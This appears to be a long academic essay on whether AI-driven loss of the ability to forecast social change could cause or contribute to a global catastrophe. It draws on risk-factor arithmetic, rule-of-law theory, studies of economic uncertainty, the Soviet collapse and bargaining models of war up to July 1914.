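Still, influence, in the sense of being able to get roughly what one aims at, requires some foresight, though the reverse isn't true. Kulveit and colleagues include forecasting tools, such as conditional prediction markets, among their proposals for strengthening human influence. A complete loss of policy foresight would be a kind of disempowerment that left even the rulers without control. A partial loss is much less clearly a catastrophe in itself, because a government that can forecast three months ahead can still get food to a hungry city. It is therefore coherent to call the loss itself a catastrophe, but the loss would have to be more extreme and lasting than anyone has given good reason to expect.

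### Causes that work together

The alternative is that lost foresight helps to bring about a catastrophe of a more familiar kind. Accounts of how AI could do harm without a sudden takeover usually involve several causes at once. Bales divides his into three claims:

- HARMS: AI will do harm in several distinct ways, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the spread of dangerous weapons.
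- INTERACTION: together these will do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: the total will be large enough to "cause or constitute" an existential catastrophe.

If cyberattacks alone would do 3 units of harm and disinformation alone 2, but the two together do 12, then 7 of the 12 come from the interaction. Bales argues that we should generally expect such extra harm because some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people can buy protection from the damage and so have less reason to stop it. When society is changing unusually fast, disinformation can leave people too ignorant and divided to agree on what is wrong.

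Lost foresight fits best with this last problem, although Bales is mostly concerned there with what people know about the present. It could also worsen the exhaustion, since a government that cannot tell which emergency is coming has to spread its staff and money over all of them. But lost foresight would be an addition to Bales's model. He assumes that change stays slow enough for humans to engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools and nimbler institutions, and an extreme loss of foresight would break that assumption. He also sets aside the ways AI might help, because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong, and he argues only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate.

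Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. The *decisive* hypothesis is that the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a single superintelligent system whose effects reach everywhere at once. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many AI systems cause smaller disruptions, which spread through particular parts of society and gradually weaken it until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses have left the world fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents, markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source turn on one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

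Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but since most of the affected economies recovered, it does little to support the claim that the world could not recover. Her scenario is a thought experiment that shows how a collapse could happen but doesn't establish how likely one is.

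She also quotes Ord as treating a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". By that usage, decades of failing foresight could not be the catastrophe, though the war at the end of them could. This disagreement is mainly about terminology. The more important question is whether a cause that does damage only in combination with others can be a risk "in its own right".

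Almost every catastrophic risk depends on other conditions, so that dependence alone can't rule out the loss of forecasting. An engineered virus can't cause a pandemic unless it can reach people who lack immunity, but it still counts as a catastrophic risk in its own right because those conditions are nearly always present. A reasonable test is therefore how common the other conditions are. If losing the ability to forecast social change could cause a catastrophe given only armed rivals, connected banks and countries that import their food, it is a catastrophic risk in its own right, because the world already has all three. If it could do so only when an unrelated disaster, such as a supervolcano eruption, struck at the same time, it is only a risk factor. Bales requires that the harms and their interactions add up to a catastrophe, but he doesn't set the stricter requirement that the catastrophe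 would not have happened without the interactions.

### How much would a risk factor contribute?

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, Ord measured a risk factor by how far the total risk over the coming century would fall if the factor were removed. He put the total at one in six, and guessed that removing war between great powers would eliminate about a tenth of it, or one in sixty. That is far more than the whole risk from asteroids, even though he classes asteroids as a risk and great-power war as a risk factor.

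The same method works for catastrophes in the wider sense. As an invented example, suppose the risk of a global catastrophe this century is 5% if people keep their present foresight and 9% if they lose it. The loss would then add four percentage points to the risk. But if the loss has a one in ten chance of happening, the overall risk today is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 9% = 5.4%, and ruling out the loss would lower it by only 0.4 points.

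Contributions measured this way can overlap. Suppose that three of the four points come from great-power wars that better foresight would have prevented. Abolishing such wars would remove the same three points, so both the wars and the lost foresight contribute them, and adding the two contributions together would count them twice. Lost foresight can therefore contribute to the risk even when the harm comes through a war.

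Ord distrusts arguments that rely on two unlikely disasters coinciding. If two independent disasters each have a one in a hundred chance, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. Such arguments work only if one disaster makes the other much more likely. Losing the ability to forecast social change might do this, since it could affect many dangers at once. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that even moderate climate change might strain governments enough to raise the largest risks by about a tenth, and losing foresight could strain governments in a similar way. But he was only sketching numbers, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for the loss of foresight.

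Such an estimate would be hard to make. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the pseudonymous researcher poppinfresh (2022) distinguishes three ways rivalry between great powers could lead to catastrophe. Tension could make other dangers worse without a war, a war could be the catastrophe, or a war could leave humanity too weak to survive something else. The researcher puts the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100 at about 1% to 2%, and expects more research to change some of the model's underlying probabilities tenfold. The model omits tension without war because even the direction of its effect is uncertain, given that frightened states may also build better defences. The effect of lost foresight is similarly uncertain, since it could make governments either reckless or careful.

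Ord also warned that people can easily abuse the idea of a risk factor to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Foresight is an obvious candidate for such abuse, since almost any improvement in education, statistics or journalism would help people foresee something.

### Telling a cause from a symptom

Suppose historians found that disasters followed 9% of the periods in which forecasts failed and 5% of other periods. The difference would not show that losing foresight did any harm, because upheaval might have caused both the extra disasters and the failed forecasts. In that case, better forecasting would not have prevented any of the extra disasters.

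Greaves would rather judge an event by what it brings about than by how bad things look once one learns of it. In Greaves's example, a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly uses AI to make its rule permanent, while its subjects go on hoping to overthrow it. If they later discover the truth, their prospects will look far worse than they did the day before, but the takeover had already ruined those prospects. Applying this approach to lost foresight means comparing societies that are alike in everything except how much they can foresee.

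### Two worlds

A thought experiment can make that comparison exact. Two worlds go through the same century of AI-driven upheaval, but people in only one of them could forecast it.

Suppose first that two worlds go through exactly the same events, down to each death and bankruptcy, but people foresaw them in only one. Those people either did nothing or did nothing that helped. The world without warning does not seem much worse. The forewarned could put their affairs in order and say goodbye, but they also lived for years in dread. A war that kills ten million people is about equally terrible whether or not anyone expected it. Ignorance by itself therefore adds little to a catastrophe, and if losing foresight is very bad, it must be because of what the loss prevents people from doing.

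Now suppose that the two worlds share only the outside shocks, and that people are free to respond. One of ten possible shocks, such as a crop failure or the closure of a major port, will happen. Measured in the same units, the shock does 30 of harm if people are unprepared and 5 if they are prepared, and preparing for any one shock uses 2 of resources. The forewarned world prepares for the right one, for a total of 2 + 5 = 7. The other world does better to prepare for all ten, for a total of 20 + 5 = 25, than to do nothing and suffer 30. Losing foresight then leaves it 18 units worse off. If general precautions, such as grain stores and spare hospital beds, covered all ten shocks for 6 units, its total would be 11, and it would be only 4 units worse off. Broad preparation can therefore substitute for foresight, and the harm from losing foresight is catastrophic only if that preparation takes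 very large resources or doesn't work. If no preparation could have helped against the shock, foresight would have been worth nothing here either.

This version leaves out events that happen only because people cannot foresee one another's actions. In the country described at the start, ministers keep the army on alert because they cannot predict what the rival state will do, with no crop failure or other outside shock involved. Better foresight would make such events rarer as well as easier to cope with. They are the strongest case for lost foresight being enough to cause a catastrophe, because it needs only rivals who are already armed, and because general precautions may make matters worse. Unlike a grain store, an army on alert is a precaution that can threaten a rival, who has to guess what it is for.

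## Why stable societies depend on predictability

Most people's plans depend on strangers. A baker who signs a ten-year lease relies on a landlord, a bank, a tax office, a court and several hundred customers, most of whom she has never met. Premise 1 is that a stable society needs such people to behave roughly as others expect. Several legal and social theorists have argued for similar, though usually narrower, claims.

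### Rules people can plan around

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the rule of law helps people make plans. A government under the rule of law fixes and announces its rules beforehand, so citizens can foresee "with fair certainty" when officials will use force against them. Hayek compared such rules to a highway code, which tells drivers how to behave at a junction but not where to go. He also thought that when a government plans an economy in detail, it makes planning harder for everyone else, because officials who decide case by case are hard to predict.

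In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), Hayek argued that the law can protect only some expectations, and that a market works partly by disappointing others. The baker can expect a court to enforce her lease, but not to keep a cheaper bakery from opening across the road. On this view, no legal system could guarantee the nineteen-year-old in the hypothetical country that bookkeeping will still pay in five years. Hayek therefore supports premise 1 for rules, but not for jobs, prices or technologies.

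In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make usable law. The ruler can decide each case without a rule, keep the rules secret, apply them to past acts, or word them so that nobody understands them. The rules can also contradict one another, demand the impossible, change so often that nobody can act on them, or differ from what officials enforce. Fuller thought that a complete failure in any of these ways would leave a country with no legal system. A parliament that rewrites employment law twice in eighteen months has failed only partly. Its citizens would pay more for lawyers and sign shorter contracts, but most would still know basic laws such as the ban on theft.

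People may need forecasts less than the premise implies. In *Trust* (1968), the sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that nobody could work through everything that other people might do, and that someone without any trust could not even get out of bed in the morning. Trust allows people to act as if one of many possible futures were already settled. A baker, for example, leaves her money in the bank without estimating the probability that it will fail. A society can therefore function despite a good deal of uncertainty that its members never think about.

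Trust in a bank or a currency rests largely on each person's belief that others trust it too. Once depositors doubt this, each has a reason to withdraw before the rest, and a sound bank can fail within days. Luhmann thought that people can also act on distrust, but that doing so takes more effort because they have to collect more information and guard against more betrayals. If he is right, a loss of predictability may go unnoticed for years while people still trust, and then have sudden effects when they stop.

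### Why uncertainty can make people more predictable

The economist Langlois (2019) uses a simple game to measure how far an institution makes behaviour orderly. Two people each choose repeatedly among three actions, which gives nine possible combinations. If f is the frequency of each combination, the entropy of the game is

H = −Σ f log f,

where the sum runs over all nine. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is about 3.17 if all nine are equally common and zero if the players always end up in the same one, as when everybody drives on the left. Langlois defines a social institution as a mechanism that reduces entropy.

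That describes what rules do, but not why people would stick to them. Ronald Heiner, another economist, offered an explanation in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983). People are often not competent enough to find the best action in a difficult situation, so having more options also gives them more chances to choose badly. Heiner asked when someone should add a new action to her repertoire, given that she will sometimes use it at the wrong moment. His reliability condition is that she should do so only if

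r / w > (l / g) × (1 − π) / π.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the probability that circumstances are right for the action.
- r is the probability that she takes the action when they are right.
- w is the probability that she takes it when they are wrong.
- g is her gain from taking it at the right time.
- l is her loss from taking it at the wrong time.

The left side is her reliability, and the right side is the lowest reliability at which the action is worth having. That minimum is higher when mistakes do more harm or the right occasion is rarer.

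Suppose a wholesaler can switch suppliers whenever she thinks her current one is about to fail. Switching is right in one month out of ten. A timely switch gains her 10, and a needless one loses her 5. Her reliability is the percentage of failures she spots divided by the percentage of other months in which she switches needlessly, and switching is worthwhile only if this ratio exceeds (5/10) × (0.9/0.1) = 4.5. In calm times she spots 80% of failures and switches needlessly in 10% of the other months, so her reliability is 8 and she benefits from switching. When conditions become confusing, she spots only 60% of failures and switches needlessly in 20% of the other months. Her reliability drops to 3, and she would do better never to switch.

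According to Living Economics, an educational website that summarises Heiner's article, greater uncertainty therefore leads people to use a smaller range of actions and behave more predictably. This counts against the argument that losing predictability could be catastrophic, because if confused people fall back on simple rules, they become easier for others to predict, and the loss partly corrects itself. The landlords who want their rent weekly are following such a rule, and their tenants can predict the demand.

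The correction has limits. A narrow repertoire leaves out actions that would help in rare situations, and the old rule may stop suiting ordinary ones. If suppliers began to fail every second month, the minimum reliability the wholesaler needs to justify switching would fall to 0.5, and even her poor reliability of 3 would be enough. But she would first have to notice that failures had become common. Heiner's mechanism steadies a society of confused people while their rules still work, but does much less when good rules go out of date faster than people can replace them.

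### Investment and the value of waiting

The best-understood economic harm from unpredictability is that it delays decisions people cannot reverse. Suppose a firm can build a plant for 100, and the plant will bring in either 150 or 60, with equal chances, depending on how parliament words a new law. If the firm builds now, it can expect 105 on average, a gain of 5. If it waits until it knows the outcome, it builds only in the good case, so it gains 50 half the time and nothing otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 25 on average, or about 24 if the wait is a year and the interest rate is 5%. So the firm waits, even though building today would be profitable on average.

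Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, used this reasoning to explain why investment rises and falls so sharply over the business cycle. His rule in the 1980 working paper was to invest only if delay costs more than the chance that investing now will prove a mistake, multiplied by the likely size of the mistake. In the example, that product is 0.5 × 40 = 20, which is the difference between the value of waiting (25) and the value of building now (5). The difference would still be 20 if the good outcome were 200, because building now would be worth 30 and waiting 50. Only the bad outcomes affect the difference, and they matter even to an investor who enjoys taking risks.

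Bernanke also showed why experience matters. In his example, an investor has an urn of white and black marbles and uses the share of white ones to estimate how often conditions will be good. She adds a marble after each new observation. If the urn holds 100 marbles, half of them white, one more white marble moves her estimate from 50% to 50.5%. If it holds only two, one of them white, the same addition moves her estimate from 50% to 67%. Social change that makes old data irrelevant in effect empties the urn, so the next observation is very informative and she has more reason to wait for it.

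Bernanke noted, however, that uncertainty does not affect the investment decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon, since the firm would learn nothing by waiting. If nobody could find out how the law would work until after the plant was built, the firm might as well build today. In this model, permanent uncertainty would therefore make investment less profitable rather than stop it. The firm would earn an average of 5 from each project, when foresight would have let it earn 25. Frequent new surprises are more likely to keep firms waiting, since each month would settle some questions and raise others.

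In line with Hayek and Fuller, Robert Pindyck argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that governments wanting more investment may gain more from stable and credible policy than from tax incentives or lower interest rates.

### What happened when uncertainty rose

*The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression* (Romer, 1990) argues that the stock-market crash of October 1929 left people in the United States unsure of their future incomes, so they put off buying durable goods such as cars. A household that buys a car can resell it only at a loss, while buying bread gives up little flexibility. Forecasters at the time expressed less confidence in their own predictions. Spending on durables fell drastically in late 1929, while spending on perishable goods rose slightly. This contrast is the most persuasive evidence, because people who simply felt poorer would probably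 have cut back on both.

Romer also found that durable-goods output tended to fall when share prices were volatile, but this result allowed consumers only three months to react. If they have twelve months or more, the effect of volatility is no longer significant and the previous year's share returns matter instead, which suggests that lost wealth reduced output more than volatility did.

Bloom (2009), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, looked for the same effect after 17 jumps in American stock-market volatility between 1962 and 2008, including those after the Cuban missile crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He estimated how the economy usually moved after such jumps, controlling for the level of share prices. Industrial production fell by about 1% within four months, then began to recover, and rebounded from the seventh month. In Bloom's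 model of the firm, uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which managers neither hire nor fire. Productivity growth also falls, because workers and capital stop moving from weak firms to strong ones. While managers wait, they respond less to prices and interest rates, so a government's usual remedies work poorly just after the shock.

These movements do not prove that uncertainty caused the falls, since a recession can itself make the future harder to predict. *Uncertainty and Business Cycles* (Ludvigson, Ma and Ng, 2021) tried to separate cause from effect by limiting what the underlying shocks could plausibly have been. It concluded that uncertainty about the wider economy is often a response to falling output, while uncertainty about financial markets is a likely cause of it. The working-paper version adds that economic uncertainty still makes downturns from other causes substantially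 worse. *Two Gaussians, Too Many* (2026) finds the same pattern, using data up to June 2025 and a statistical method that needs no economic assumptions about which shock drives which.

Experiments can test for causation by changing what people believe. In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen households different information about future economic growth. Some of it changed how much growth they expected, and some changed how sure they were. Among households expecting the same growth, those made less certain by the information spent significantly less each month, and the effect persisted. This is the best evidence that uncertainty itself does harm, although it concerns ordinary doubts about growth in countries whose shops and banks were working normally.

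Repeated shocks may do more harm when they come in a row. *Causality versus Serial Correlation* (2026) finds that consecutive rises in policy uncertainty push up inflation by more than the same rises would separately. But two other measures of uncertainty, based on financial markets, are associated with lower inflation, so "uncertainty" probably covers several things with different effects. *Intentionally Overidentifying Local Projections* (2026) uses monthly data from 1985 to 2014 and finds lower employment and industrial production after rises in policy uncertainty, but does not treat the result as causal.

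In 2025 the United States announced a series of tariffs, and businesses had to guess which ones would last. The International Chamber of Commerce reported in *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* that policy uncertainty reached almost 3.5 times its historical average, the highest level on record. The report includes an estimate by Oxford Economics that this uncertainty had cut business investment by 1.4% across ten large economies. The estimate is based on the past relationship between uncertainty and investment, and assumes that this relationship still held.

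Trade uncertainty may have done less economic harm than expected. Economists at Goldman Sachs had feared that it would reduce output by about 0.3% in the United States and 0.9% in the euro area, but their *Trade uncertainty has a smaller impact on the economy than feared* called the actual effect on activity "barely visible". The IMF's *Even as Global Uncertainty Surges, Economic Sentiment Remains Positive* (2025) found that sentiment dipped briefly but stayed above its historical average. In *Uncertainty about Uncertainty*, Ahir, Bloom and Furceri (2025) noted that uncertainty measures that usually move together had diverged. Some of the harm may still be to come, since Brookings' *Four reasons Trump's economic agenda hasn't tanked the economy* points out that America's trading partners had only just begun to look for alternatives. Bernanke's limit also suggests that firms may have seen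 no point in waiting for the uncertainty to end if they expected it to last.

A 1% fall in industrial production that reverses within a year is not a catastrophe. All these studies concern societies in which courts functioned, employers paid wages and money kept most of its value. They show that moderate uncertainty does moderate harm, mostly for a short time, but they cannot show what would happen if people could no longer rely on courts, wages or money.

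### Steering by correcting mistakes

Critics of premise 1 can accept all of this and reply that societies steer mainly by correcting errors. Popper's remedy for unforeseen consequences was for reformers to change one institution at a time, so that they could see what each change did. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials mostly work in a similar way already. They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one that enough people can agree on, and expect to return to the problem later. They don't try to rank all their values or predict every consequence. Because the steps are small, experience with earlier ones gives officials a fair idea of what the next will do.

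This objection is strong because experts have a poor record of forecasting. A society that already gets by without reliable forecasts might lose most of its long-range foresight and hardly notice.

But correction takes time. Someone has to notice the harm, officials have to agree on a response, and the response has to take effect. If a harm doubles every D months and all this takes L months, the harm meanwhile grows by a factor of

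2^(L/D).

A harm that doubles yearly grows about 1.4-fold during a six-month delay, so muddling through is adequate, but one that doubles monthly grows 64-fold. Few harms can double monthly for long, but even a short burst can do a lot of damage. In March 2020, COVID-19 infections doubled about every three days in many places, so a week's delay meant roughly five times as many infections. Foresight has the same effect as a faster response. If officials saw the monthly-doubling harm coming four months ahead, they could begin work early, and it would have grown only fourfold when their measures took effect.

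Delay can also lead to overcorrection. Suppose a town needs 100 more welders and training takes two years. The local college admits 100 extra students, sees the same shortage the next year, and admits another 100. When the second group graduates, the town has 100 welders too many. A simple forecast that the first group would fill the gap would have prevented this.

Governments cannot correct a mistake that nobody can undo, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen. They also cannot correct one if so much changes at once that officials cannot tell which policy did the harm. In a related criticism of Lindblom's case for small steps, the political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued in 1964 that the method works well only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. Rapid social change removes that continuity. Errors also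 accumulate, however slowly the world changes, if governments punish the people who report them.

Repeated correction can add to uncertainty. Bloom notes that Congress debated tax incentives to revive investment after the attacks of September 2001, and that the Federal Reserve's policy committee then listed the outcome as a key uncertainty for investment. Bloom suggests that a government may sometimes do better to act decisively and occasionally be wrong than to deliberate for months.

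The objection therefore narrows premise 1 but does not defeat it. A society still needs to foresee the effects of its small steps over roughly the time it takes to correct a mistake, and it needs elections, courts and statistics offices to keep working during that time. The minimum foresight required depends on how fast the society is changing, so it could fall below that minimum even if its forecasters were no worse than before.

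### The Soviet collapse

Very few people foresaw the Soviet collapse of 1989–91, yet it did not cause a global disaster, which suggests that losing predictability is not enough to destroy a society. The Soviet Union, which had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads, lost its European allies in a few months and broke into fifteen countries two years later. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which only 5% of East Germans said they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik had asked in the title of a 1970 essay whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, but he expected a war with China to bring it down.

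The collapse of the Soviet bloc surprised experts, but most of it was peaceful. Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks, and three protesters died in the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991. However, more than a thousand people died in the Romanian revolution, and wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Tajikistan killed tens of thousands. Yugoslavia, a communist federation outside the Soviet bloc, broke up in the same years, and about 100,000 people died in Bosnia alone. In an official estimate of October 1990, American intelligence analysts had predicted that Yugoslavia would probably dissolve within two years, with serious communal violence. The collapse that experts predicted was therefore far bloodier than the one that surprised them, so a lack of warning does not explain the difference.

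The Soviet Union's peaceful collapse also left people able to predict much about how soldiers and neighbouring governments would behave, even though they could no longer foresee which state they would live in. Officers mostly obeyed orders, and control of the nuclear weapons stayed in Moscow. In December 1991 most of the former republics agreed to respect their existing borders, so a Ukrainian official could assume that Belarus would not claim a province. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent their nuclear warheads to Russia.

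Ordinary life in Russia became far less predictable in the 1990s. Prices rose roughly 26-fold in 1992, wiping out savings, and many employers stopped paying wages on time. Output fell by about two-fifths between 1990 and 1998, and male life expectancy dropped from nearly 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. It is hard to say how much of this came from people being unable to predict what would happen and how much from poverty, alcohol, failing hospitals and the end of central planning. Firms that could not rely on money adapted by trading in goods, and by 1998 barter made up about half of industrial sales.

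The Soviet case is strong evidence against the idea that a society collapses into violence once its members can no longer foresee its future. It is weaker evidence about a deeper loss of predictability, because much of the world around the Soviet Union stayed predictable. Western governments, foreign banks and international bodies worked much as before, and the new countries could borrow from them and copy their laws. If the same thing happened everywhere at once, nobody would be able to help. A single peaceful outcome is also weak evidence about the odds, especially with so many nuclear weapons involved.

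### What unpredictability protects

The Soviet case also suggests that predictability is not always good. Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms to save the Soviet system. If he had known that they would end it, he would probably never have started them, and one-party rule might have lasted much longer for several hundred million people.

Dissent in particular depends on rulers being unable to foresee it. East Germany's security service had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers, yet some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989 and the police let them pass. An accurate forecast would have helped the state more than thousands of extra police. In the earlier example of ten potential protesters, a government that knew everybody's threshold could prevent the movement by arresting one person.

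The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a government could follow all eight of Fuller's principles and still pursue wicked ends. A law that bans a religion can be public, clear and stable, and believers will know exactly when the police will come for them. Knowing this in advance lets them hide or leave, so it is better than random terror, but it does not make the law less cruel.

Hayek thought a free society also had to leave room for surprises. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he based much of his case for liberty on the fact that nobody knows beforehand who will put freedom to good use. In Langlois's game, entropy reaches zero only when both players repeat their moves forever, so they could never discover that another combination suited them better.

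Predictability and freedom are partly compatible. Citizens need to foresee how officials will treat them, but officials have no similar claim to foresee what citizens will say or whom they will support. A country can have predictable police and unpredictable elections, and many of the most stable ones do. But people who are free to change their trade, faith or politics surprise their neighbours as well as their rulers. A bookkeeper may suffer as much from someone else's invention as from a capricious law.

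## Unpredictability as a cause of war and of failed crisis decisions

War is the most direct way that losing foresight could kill very large numbers of people. The ministers in the hypothetical country keep their army on alert because they cannot tell what the rival state will do, and the two sides could end up in a war that neither intended. But governments have always known rather little about their rivals, and most of their disputes end without war. Whether worse forecasts make war more likely depends on who is forecasting what, and better forecasts sometimes increase the danger.

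### The deal that both sides should prefer

War destroys lives and resources, so two states would both do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement they would reach by fighting. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a theory of war has to explain why they fight instead.

In his model, states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes the whole territory. Each side loses c by fighting, in the same units. On average A gets p − c from a war, so it refuses any smaller share. B gets 1 − p − c on average, so it will let A have anything up to p + c. Any division that gives A between p − c and p + c is therefore better for both sides than a war.

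Suppose c is 0.1 and both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.55. Any share for A from 0.45 to 0.65 will keep the peace. Now suppose A believes its chance is 0.7, while B believes A's chance is 0.4. A demands at least 0.6 and B offers at most 0.5, so no deal is possible.

A deal is impossible only if the two forecasts differ by more than the combined costs of fighting. Here they differ by 0.3, and the costs total 0.2. The accuracy of the forecasts doesn't matter. If both forecasts are 0.55 and the true probability is 0.9, the two sides can still settle. So can two governments that have no idea who would win and both assume even odds. On this account, a general loss of predictability is dangerous only if it makes the rivals' estimates diverge.

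The cost of war is an important exception. If c is really 0.4 but both sides think it is 0.1, forecasts that differ by 0.3 prevent a deal that they would have reached had they known the true cost. The same arithmetic is reassuring about nuclear war. If each side expects to lose at least half of what the territory is worth, the forecasts would have to differ by more than 1 to prevent a deal, which is impossible.

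The model assumes that the sides can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually can, since states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. The model also assumes that leaders would not choose an all-or-nothing gamble over an even split. He thinks few leaders have preferred the gamble, though Hitler may have.

### Where conflicting forecasts come from

The historian Geoffrey Blainey had earlier reached a similar view by studying about three centuries of wars. According to a Hoover Institution review of his book *The Causes of War* (1973), he argued that wars usually begin when two sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power, and that war is unlikely if neither is confident of winning. He thought "miscalculation" explained little, because somebody has miscalculated before every war.

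Blainey listed seven things that shape these estimates, and only one is military strength. Leaders also guess what outside nations will do, how united each country is, and whether its economy could sustain the war. Those guesses are partly forecasts of social change, so rivals have more to disagree about when social change is harder to forecast. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) similarly argues that domestic uncertainty makes leaders more likely to form inconsistent estimates of their rivals, and so more likely to fight. But upheaval can also restrain leaders. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition of Blainey's book, notes that disunity at home makes them less optimistic and less inclined to choose war.

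Fearon thinks disagreement about the odds of victory needs explaining too. Fully rational governments with the same evidence should agree on the odds, and governments with different evidence could share it. Often they can't, because each has reasons to bluff or to hide what it knows. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Japan could not have persuaded the Russians by telling them this, and explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan.

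Governments that agree about their relative strength can still go to war if one of them does not know how costly the other would find it. Suppose p is still 0.55 and A's cost is still 0.1, but B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3, and only B knows which. If A demands 0.60, B gives way in either case. If A demands 0.85, B gives way if its cost is 0.3 and otherwise fights, which leaves A with 0.45. The larger demand is worth 0.65 to A on average, more than the 0.60 it could get safely, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of war. If B's cost were equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.1, the largest demand B might accept would be 0.65. That demand would be worth only 0.55 to A on average, so A would demand 0.60 instead.

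Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds a similar switch in a model of a government facing a group whose military power is uncertain. The government divides resources in a way that guarantees peace when the uncertainty is low, but is willing to risk war when it is high. The historical record seems to show the opposite. Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, devised a measure of how uncertain the outcome of a conflict would be, and found that states are on average more cautious when this uncertainty is greater. The two results may be compatible, because Bas and Schub study the element of chance in war itself, which neither side can remove, while the risky demand in the example depends on B knowing something that A does not.

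False confidence may matter more than either. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that justified certainty about an opponent's forces calms a crisis, but that leaders and their advisers often overstate how precise their information is. They do this most when the officials who run diplomacy don't help make the estimates, or when the leaders have never been in combat. If so, a world where everyone knew that forecasts had stopped working might be safer than one where leaders still trusted them.

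### When a good forecast tempts a state to strike

Suppose A is growing stronger and both sides know it. A would win a war this decade with probability 0.3 and one next decade with probability 0.8. The territory is worth 1 in each decade. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner holds the territory for both decades.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, the most it can get this decade is the whole territory, worth 1. Next decade A will demand 0.9 and leave B with 0.1, because by then B could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, so B attacks even if A offers it the whole territory today.

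Both sides could do better than war. If B kept 0.7 of the territory in both decades, it would get 1.4 and A would get 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 A can expect from a war. But A cannot bind itself to keep that bargain once it is strong, and B knows this. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of war. In this example, neither side is mistaken about anything, and if B had failed to foresee A's rise, it would have accepted 0.7 this decade and lost the rest peacefully in the next.

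This is a serious objection to the simple thesis that losing foresight leads to war, and Powell supports it with a historical case. In the 1930s the British government was deeply unsure what Hitler wanted and made one concession after another. It became more willing to fight as it learned more. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

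In Powell's version of the model, which has many rounds and patient governments, the declining side fights if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stakes that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth, a rise of more than 0.25 is enough. If it would destroy half, no rise is enough, because Δ would have to be greater than 1. Nuclear weapons should therefore discourage preventive war as well, unless a government believes that it can strike cheaply.

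Uncertainty matters again when the rising state can hide what it is doing. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment. If a rival can see the investment, the rival's threat to attack first deters the project and peace lasts. If it can't, it may attack without conclusive evidence that a project exists, because it fears a shift in power and can't rule one out.

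Powell describes how the cost of staying ready can also lead to war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "either drive us to war" or lead to some kind of dictatorship. A state may attack a rival that it could deter indefinitely if doing so would cost more than trying to remove the threat. The ministers who keep their army on alert because they cannot predict their neighbour face this kind of expense.

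### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War tests these ideas well because it combined a feared shift in power with several bad forecasts. German leaders acted on a forecast they trusted, that Russia's army would keep growing. The political scientist Jack Levy writes that they wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's rise was enough to cause the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would stand aside while Austria-Hungary punished Serbia.

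On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but German leaders had no way to distinguish it from a bluff, and the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was concealing how strongly his government supported Austria-Hungary, partly so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. According to Fearon, this may be why the British foreign secretary saw the need for a stronger warning only on 29 July, a day after Austria-Hungary had declared war.

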